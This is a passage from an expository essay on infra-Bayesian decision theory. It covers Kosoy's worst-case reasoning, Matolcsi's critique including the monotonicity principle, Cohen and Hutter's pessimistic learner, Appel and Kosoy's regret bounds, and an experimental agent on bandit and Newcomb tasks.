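| Weight 0.99 on an ordinary day, 0.01 on that law | 9.9 | 9.811 | Work |
| The same weights, but calling costs only 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.909 | Call |

With a single law, the reasoner spends every day saying goodbye. With the mixture, she goes to work, because the 0.1 she would lose on an ordinary day outweighs a gain of 1 that has a weight of only 0.01. She takes a precaution only if it would lose her less than about 0.0101 on an ordinary day. This seems sensible, and a Bayesian who gave the meteor a probability of 1 per cent would do the same.

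But few people think a meteor is that likely. The reasoner gave a weight of 0.01 to not knowing what will happen, and Nature assigned all of that weight to a meteor. A Bayesian who put the chance at one in a million would give up at most about a millionth of a unit for the same precaution. The mixture therefore limits the pessimism without removing it, and the limit depends on how much weight the reasoner gives to laws that permit a disaster.

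Experience lowers that weight by an amount that depends on what she did. Suppose she called her parents in the morning and no meteor has come by evening. On a scale where 10 units count as 1, the call would have been worth 0.1 if the meteor had come, so the difference $V(1)-V(0)$ for the law that allows both cases is 0.1. Its weight falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If she went to work instead, the difference is zero and the law's weight falls to zero. A Bayesian would learn the same amount from a day without a meteor however she had spent it. Whether she called or went to work, the old law no longer affects ordinary decisions that evening, but another law may allow a meteor tomorrow.

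### Unknown and unknowable

According to Kosoy, infra-Bayesianism "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". For instance, a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but some hypothesis in the prior puts an upper limit on the chance. An infra-Bayesian can learn that the limit holds and plan her day accordingly. Kosoy was answering critics, who often describe the theory as the most paranoid possible. One of them argued that a reasoner in a mostly harmless world should do better with ordinary Bayesian methods.

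Kosoy compares this to logic. Someone who knows the axioms of a theory but not which of its models is real can rely only on what is true in all of them. By assuming the worst model, she gets every gain that she could prove was available.

"Unknowable" has to mean unknowable *to this reasoner*, given the laws in her prior. Suppose a fair coin produces every second digit of a sequence, and another agent, who seems to like 1s, picks the rest. If the reasoner's only law leaves those other digits free, she will never bet on them, however many 1s she sees. She needs another law in her prior, for example that each of these digits is a 1 with a probability of at least 55 per cent. With equal weights on the two laws, an even-money bet of one unit on a 1 has a value of

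$$\tfrac12(0.10) + \tfrac12(-1) = -0.45,$$

so she turns down a single bet. Over a long series, she can make a few test bets and continue if she does well. Those digits were unknowable under the first prior and became knowable under the second. The charge of pessimism is therefore weak against a reasoner with a rich stock of laws, and strong against one whose laws cover little of what matters to her.

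Some readers asked why Nature has to be hostile, since a reasoner could assume the *best* case within each law. Kosoy replies that assuming the worst case guarantees that, if the laws are learnable, a patient enough reasoner will do about as well as the true law allows it to guarantee. Assuming the best case gives no such guarantee. Kosoy also cites an unpublished theorem that nearly any guarantee someone might want from a policy can be expressed as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

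Minimax regret fits this form if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the earlier example, a doctor chose between tablets and injections for two strains of a disease. The best treatment for strain X cures 60 patients in a hundred, and the best for strain Y cures 70. Attaching a constant of 10 to strain X and zero to strain Y makes the best result 70 in both cases. Tablets then score 70 for strain X and 50 for strain Y, while injections score 55 and 70. The worst score is 50 for tablets and 55 for injections, so the doctor picks injections, as she did when she minimised regret.

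This flexibility is useful mathematically, but it weakens the claim that an infradistribution describes the world. The constant of 10 depends on which treatments the hospital offers and contains no information about the disease.

### A mostly critical review

Matolcsi published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, at the end of a three-and-a-half-month research fellowship. He accepted that Kosoy had chosen important questions and thought the theory handled decisions against an accurate predictor well. His main complaint was that so much mathematics had produced few results. He had expected the imposing formulas to solve most of the problems described in the introductions, but found mostly definitions and conjectures. In his technical account of the same date, he called the general performance guarantees "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory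 brings them closer.

He later explained the complaint by comparing infra-Bayesianism to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Complex analysis has many beautiful theorems about these functions, which he calls internal results, but mathematicians took it up so widely because it also had external results, which settled questions they already had, such as how the prime numbers are distributed. He thinks infra-Bayesianism has plenty of internal results and very few external ones. Kosoy partly agreed, but said that the line between the two depends on the original question. If the aim is a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is part of that theory, then a theorem about infra-Bayesian agents already bears on the question. That is a reasonable defence of a young research programme, but it gives an outsider little reason to choose infra-Bayesianism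 over a rival.

Matolcsi and Kosoy also disagree about what a guarantee should cover. It bothers Matolcsi that a learner can satisfy its guarantee on the square-free sequence without ever learning the rule about fourth digits. According to Matolcsi's explanation, Kosoy thinks only the total score matters. She adds that a learner might have good reason to guess a fourth digit wrongly, since in some worlds a wrong guess could make other digits easier to predict. Her reply works when guesses affect the world, but in Matolcsi's example they don't, so the learner just misses points it could have had.

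Matolcsi also suspects that the laws would have to be almost as detailed as complete models before a learner could do well with them. If so, infra-Bayesianism would share the weakness it was meant to remove. It also inherits the old problem that a learner with a very broad set of hypotheses needs an enormous amount of evidence to choose among them. Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal reasoner for the theory to predict what they do. He writes that a better theory of optimisation would not have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Kosoy expects that, while understanding is so shallow, researchers will learn more from working out the mathematics than from philosophical argument.

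His most serious objection concerns *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an extension that Kosoy published in 2021. Its agents care about which computations the universe runs, but they can't give any computation a negative value, a restriction called the *monotonicity principle*. Such an agent would create a hell full of suffering people in return for an ice cream, because the ice cream has a positive value and the suffering counts as zero. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argues that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem under reasonable assumptions.

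Suppose every law requires certain events but forbids none. Nature can then add any number of bad events that the law doesn't mention. If the agent tries to prevent one of them, Nature's worst choice still includes it, so trying doesn't raise the guarantee. The agent therefore behaves as if bad events didn't matter. A law that forbids some events would restore the reason to prevent them, so whether the problem arises depends on which laws the agent can learn.

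Kosoy accepts that the principle is a serious problem. She suggests, among other things, that the reachable universe is probably finite, so an agent that turned a region into a hell couldn't use that region for something good. Matolcsi found this too weak to rely on, because an agent in a hurry could still force people into labour camps if that let it fill more of the universe with happy lives later. He considered physicalism a failed framework for this reason. Work on the problem has continued, and the online index *Infra-Bayesianism* lists Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* from April 2025.

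### A different kind of pessimist

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed another worst-case learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It starts as a Bayesian with a set of complete world models. At each step it collects its most probable models until their combined probability passes a threshold, then prefers the policy with the best worst case among them. A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the learner more cautious. Such a cautious learner would rarely explore, so it can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. In the long run it roughly matches or outperforms the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often.

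Cohen and Hutter's rule for choosing acts looks much like an infra-Bayesian one, as Cohen remarked in a discussion with Kosoy, but it serves a different purpose in each theory. Cohen and Hutter assume realisability, meaning that the true world is among the learner's models, and use pessimism to prevent irreversible harm. Kosoy and Appel drop realisability and leave irreversible harm aside. Kosoy thought it might be possible to merge the two theories.

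Learning theorists call an irreversible mistake a *trap*. In Matolcsi's example, a learner chooses between two moves on its first turn, one of which leads to the smallest possible loss forever and the other to the largest. It has two opposite hypotheses about which move is which. No policy has low regret under both, because the learner gets evidence only after it can no longer use it. Infra-Bayesian learning theory, like classical learning theory, excludes such cases by considering only hypotheses that a learner can explore safely. Putting both possibilities into one credal set doesn't help, since the learner can then do no better than toss a coin. Cohen and Hutter's learner can instead leave the first move to its mentor.

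## What have agents built on this principle been shown to learn?

Since Matolcsi's 2023 review, Kosoy and Appel have proved limits on how much an infra-Bayesian learner loses while it finds out which laws hold, and another group has written a first program that reasons this way. The theorems concern algorithms that need too much computation to be practical, and the program handles only very small tasks.

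### A floor under the average

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study an agent that acts for $T$ rounds. In each round it chooses an action $a$, observes an outcome $o$ and collects a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. Nature tries to keep rewards low. A law $M$ assigns each action a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round, nature may pick any distribution in that set, and may base its pick on everything that has happened so far.

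An agent that takes action $a$ under law $M$ can count on an expected reward of

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu\in M(a)} E_\mu[r(a,o)].$$

If it knew the law, it could therefore guarantee $\max_a f^M(a)$ per round. The *infra-Bayesian regret* of a policy π compares its total reward with that guarantee:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T) = \max_{\theta}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a) - E_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

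where θ ranges over every way Nature could behave within the law. An agent learns a class of laws if this regret grows more slowly than $T$ under each of them. Its average reward then ends up close to the guaranteed value, or above it.

Nature cannot prevent this by making a bad action look good for a while, because it must first give the agent real rewards for that action. Suppose the agent has two levers, and the first gives a reward of 1 at least 40 per cent of the time. The agent usually pulls the lever with the better record so far, and tries the other more and more rarely. Nature can lure it to the second lever only by keeping that lever's average reward at about 0.4 or higher. Once that average drops below the first lever's, the agent goes back to the first.

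### A second benchmark

Classical learning theory sets a higher standard, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. The bird's regret is the difference between its results and those of an all-knowing bird that uses the best policy for the actual levers.

An agent can meet the infra-Bayesian standard and still fall far short of this one. Suppose the law is that in each round lever 1 pays with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent can guarantee an average of 0.4 per round by always pulling lever 2. But if lever 1 in fact always pays with a chance of 0.7 and lever 2 with a chance of 0.4, that agent averages 0.4 per round when it could have averaged 0.7 by always pulling lever 1.

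| Policy | Average reward | Compared with the guarantee | Compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull lever 2 | 0.4 | Equal | 0.3 lower |
| Follow the better record | About 0.7 | 0.3 higher | About equal |

After 1,000 rounds, the first policy has earned 300 less than it could have, yet it has no infra-Bayesian regret. The second policy also has low regret under this law, so the standard does not distinguish between them.

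A richer class of laws can rule out always pulling lever 2. If the class also contains the law "lever 1 pays at least 60 per cent of the time", which is true here, always pulling lever 2 has a regret of 0.6 per round under that law, because the law would let Nature make lever 2 pay nothing. With the actual levers, the agent still earns 0.2 per round less than the law guarantees. Several laws can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on the whole class must earn about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. Adding laws with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.7 would close the gap completely. How well the agent does when Nature is benign therefore depends on which laws it can learn.

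For plain levers, an intermediate standard compares the agent with the single lever that would have yielded the most reward, given what Nature did. Kosoy (2024) recalls in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that an agent with $K$ levers can keep its regret against that lever to the order of $\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds, even against an adversary. This guarantee is stronger than the infra-Bayesian one, because the best lever in hindsight yields at least the reward the law guarantees. Appel and Kosoy avoid the hindsight standard because it fails in problems with several steps, which remain learnable under the infra-Bayesian standard. They cite Tian and colleagues, who found a family of such problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps.

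### How hard is a class of laws to learn?

An agent that tries an action should either earn well or learn something. Dylan Foster and colleagues formalized this idea as the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much an agent can lose while learning almost nothing from its actions. Their coefficient applies to ordinary models, which have one distribution per action. Appel and Kosoy define a version for laws.

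The definition needs a distance between distributions. The squared *Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac12\sum_o\Big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\Big)^2,$$

is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. For credal sets the distance has a direction, because a loose law can produce anything that a stricter one allows. The distance from Ψ to Φ is

$$D_H^2(\Psi\to\Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi} D_H^2(\mu,\nu),$$

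which is zero when Φ contains Ψ.

Let $\bar M$ be what the agent currently expects from each action. The coefficient is the value of another game against an opponent. The agent picks a lottery $p$ over actions, and the opponent then spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the laws in the class $\mathcal H$. Writing $w$ for those weights,

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M) = \min_p\max_w \sum_{M,a} w(M)\,p(a)\Big[\max_{a'}f^M(a') - f^{\bar M}(a)\Big],$$

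where the opponent must satisfy

$$\sum_{M,a} w(M)\,p(a)\,D_H^2\big(\bar M(a)\to M(a)\big) \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The bracket is the amount by which the law's guarantee exceeds what the agent expects to earn. The constraint limits the opponent to laws that the agent's actions would hardly reveal. A law at twice the permitted squared distance can still count, but with at most half the weight, so Appel and Kosoy call this coefficient "fuzzy". The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$, is the largest value over all beliefs $\bar M$.

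Suppose there are $K$ levers and the agent expects each to pay half the time. In each law, one lever pays at least $\frac12+g$ of the time and the rest may do anything. For small $g$, the squared distance is about $g^2/2$ on the special lever and zero on the others. If the agent pulls all levers equally often, the average is $g^2/(2K)$, so the opponent can hide an advantage of up to $g = \varepsilon\sqrt{2K}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that advantage is 0.02 for two levers and 0.04 for eight.

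### From the coefficient to regret

Appel and Kosoy's main theorem concerns an agent that predicts the outcome of each action, picks the lottery that minimises the coefficient for its current prediction, and drops laws that have strayed too far from its predictions. For any law in the class, its regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

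Here β bounds the total inaccuracy of the predictions, α bounds how much they overestimate rewards in total, and each bound may fail with probability δ. If β stays roughly constant, ε shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. A coefficient proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ then contributes regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

The two errors need separate limits because a prediction can satisfy a true law and still be too high. Suppose the law guarantees that a lever's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction has no error relative to the law, but it overestimates the average reward in every round.

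Appel and Kosoy control both errors by taking the predictions from an imaginary betting market, an idea they trace partly to earlier work by Garrabrant and colleagues. Each law has a bettor, and the market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true law profits when the odds depart from that law, but it can never own more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot depart from the law by much for long. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. With $N$ laws, β is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$, however many rounds the agent plays. This bound is 9.9 for 100 laws and δ = 0.01.

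They also prove a lower bound, which is weaker than Foster and colleagues' bound for ordinary models. The table leaves out prediction errors and logarithms.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Some agent's regret is at most | Every agent's worst regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | No result |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

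The bounds don't match, but together they show when a class has *power-law learnability*, meaning that some agent keeps its regret under every law to the order of $T^p$, for some $p$ below 1. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent can predict well enough. It is impossible if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power. Appel and Kosoy show how to meet the prediction condition for finite classes and, when there are finitely many outcomes, for classes of finite dimension.

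Power-law learnability is stricter than requiring average regret to go to zero. Average regret also goes to zero when total regret is $T/\ln T$, but after a million rounds it is still 0.072 per round, compared with 0.001 when total regret is $\sqrt T$.

### Rates for two kinds of problem

An agent with millions of possible actions cannot try them all, so it needs laws that connect them. In a *robust linear bandit*, each law corresponds to a point in a space of $Z$ dimensions. The credal set for an action contains the distributions that satisfy $W$ linear equations, such as "outcomes 2 and 3 are equally likely". The coefficients of these equations depend linearly on the law's point.

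Kosoy's thesis gave the first regret bound for this setting. Her algorithm is based on the standard *upper confidence bound* method, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the observations so far. The agent then either does well or soon learns that the hypothesis is wrong. Although it is optimistic in choosing a hypothesis, it assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open.

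Her bound grew with $Z^2$. Appel and Kosoy reduce this to

$$\tilde O\Big(Z\Big(\frac1s+1\Big)R\sqrt{WT}\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. For a class with ten dimensions, that is a tenfold improvement. Neither $s$ nor $R$ appears in the classical theory. The number $s$ is the sine of an angle between the surface that the equations define and the boundary beyond which probabilities would be negative. If the angle is small, a distribution can nearly satisfy the equations while being far from every distribution that satisfies them exactly, which makes laws harder to test. $R$ generalises the condition number of a matrix, a measure of how much a calculation magnifies errors. The number of actions doesn't appear, and the dependence on $Z$ matches the classical linear bandit.

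Their other application is *tabular reinforcement learning*, in which an agent moves among $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions in each. In the robust version, each state-action pair has a credal set of distributions over the reward and the next state, and Nature chooses one of these distributions at every step. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, Tian and colleagues had proved a bound of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. Appel and Kosoy prove one of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. They assume that total reward is at most 1 under at least one of Nature's strategies, which accounts for one of the factors of $H$.

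The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes, $T$, but faster with the number of states, $S$. If we correct for the different scales of reward and ignore constants and logarithms, it is lower only when $T$ is greater than $S^7A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that means more than 40 million episodes.

The proof for this case uses laws that constrain only what happens after one recommended action in each state. If the agent takes that action, the law guarantees a minimum for the expected sum of the reward and a value attached to the next state. Appel and Kosoy show that each full law has a substitute of this kind, which is true whenever the full law is, and that low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the full law. The agent can therefore do as well as the full law guarantees without learning the rest of it.

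None of this yields a practical algorithm. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency, and they leave open whether any algorithm can achieve a regret of order $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time on the tabular problem. Such an algorithm exists for agents that can see their opponent's moves, but they consider that assumption unnatural for an agent whose opponent represents its own ignorance. They suggest household robots, self-driving cars and share trading as possible applications.

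### A first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first proof of concept. Their agent handles tasks with finitely many outcomes and no states, so its actions never change the situation it faces next. It stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, which are enough to compute worst cases. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure and an ordinary prior on four tasks with two levers each, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

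One of their tasks uses the two levers, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for lever 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2. Each Bayesian agent it competes against is certain that each lever is at a particular end of its range, so some of them pull lever 1 and risk earning 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose lever 2. They write that their agent will stay with lever 2 even if lever 1 repeatedly gives higher rewards, and they call this correct under Knightian uncertainty. That seems too strong over a long run, because choosing the lever with the better record guarantees nearly the same 0.4 and earns much more if lever 1 is better.

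The *trap bandit* involves some learning. One lever pays 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000; in a safe world, it doesn't. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with ordinary probabilities for which lever is better but none for whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents start with probabilities for both. Regret here is classical, measured against the best policy for the actual world.

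| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

These Bayesians always took the action that looked best. Others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, the Thompson samplers did almost as badly in risky worlds, with a median regret of 595.2.

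The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped lever. Each such pull adds 9.6 to regret on average, and each pull of the worse lever in a safe world adds 0.4. A median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100. It had learned which lever gave rewards more often and used that knowledge to avoid it.

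The tasks suit a worst-case agent. The better lever is also the dangerous one, and the only Bayesians that do badly gave a probability of 1 per cent to something that happened 99 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who knows which lever is better compares $0.7 - 10q$ with 0.3, where $q$ is her probability that the world is risky, so she avoids the better lever if $q$ is above 4 per cent. A prior of one half would have protected her. When the world is usually benign, the infra-Bayesian agent does far worse than the Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues report this disadvantage, though their paper's title mentions only the advantage.

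The paper also notes that its agent's regret is still linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which use the lower standard of what a law guarantees. A law that permits both safe and risky worlds guarantees only 0.3 per round, and the agent earns that. If "safe" and "risky" were separate laws in its class, avoiding the better lever forever would have a regret of 0.4 per round under the safe law, so a learner would eventually have to test the lever. In a risky world, an agent that pulls it until the first catastrophe loses about 960 on average, however long the run. The cautious agent loses as much in a safe world after 2,400 rounds. Testing is reasonable only if the agent survives the catastrophe, as it does here. Otherwise the lever would be a trap in the strict sense, which the theorems exclude.

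The last experiment is *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains 1 dollar. An opaque box contains 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $c$, taking only the opaque box is worth $10c$ on average, and taking both is worth $1 + 10(1-c)$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $c$ is above 0.55. The agent took only the opaque box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average.

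This shows that the program can represent an environment that responds to its policy, but it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left Nature no choice to make. They note that evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking one box here. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes.

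### Does learnability favour the worst case?

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from conditions on preferences. Kosoy has suggested approaching it instead by asking which decision rules an agent could follow while still learning the law governing its environment.

In Kosoy's setting, a policy and a law together determine a credal set of distributions over short stretches of the agent's experience. A decision rule scores each set, and the best policy under a law is the one whose set scores highest. The worst-case rule scores a set by the lowest expected reward among its distributions. A class of laws is learnable under a rule if an agent that doesn't know the law can, given enough patience, get as close as we like to the best score under every law in the class. She assumes finitely many actions and observations, ordinary credal sets, and a score that changes continuously with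 the set.

The worst-case rule passes this test for laws with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy states that Hurwicz's rule, the weighted average of the best and worst cases, passes too. Any rule under which a larger set never scores lower also seems to pass, but such a rule treats Nature as a partner, and Kosoy doesn't find it interesting.

Other rules that look reasonable fail. Suppose a charity sends one shipment of medicine a day to a northern or a southern clinic. A shipment treats 100 patients if it goes where the outbreak is and 80 if it goes to the other clinic. The charity scores a plan by adding the northern clinic's worst-case daily average to the southern clinic's. Consider three laws:

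| Law | Best score | Score if shipments follow the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The outbreak is always in the north | 100 | 100 |
| The outbreak is always in the south | 100 | 100 |
| The outbreak can be anywhere | At least 80 | 0 |

Under the third law, always sending medicine north scores 80, because the northern clinic treats at least 80 patients a day and the southern one treats none. Following the outbreak scores zero, because the north gets nothing if the outbreak stays in the south and the south gets nothing if it stays in the north. The rule counts both worst cases, although they can't happen together. But the charity has to follow a lasting outbreak to do well under the first two laws, so no policy learns all three. If the charity judged plans by the worst case for the *total* number of patients treated, the conflict would disappear, because every shipment treats at least 80.

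Kosoy has not proved that learnability singles out the worst-case rule. She poses as an open problem whether any continuous rules are learnable besides Hurwicz's family and the rules that treat Nature as a partner. Even if no others are, the worst-case rule is only one end of Hurwicz's family. She responds that anyone who accepts Hurwicz's rule can restate it as worst-case reasoning about different hypotheses that are not much more complicated. Her argument also doesn't cover minimax regret, which judges a policy by comparing it with others and so can't be written as a score for one policy's credal set. Nor does it give someone who decides only once, like the stallholder, a reason to prefer the worst-case rule.
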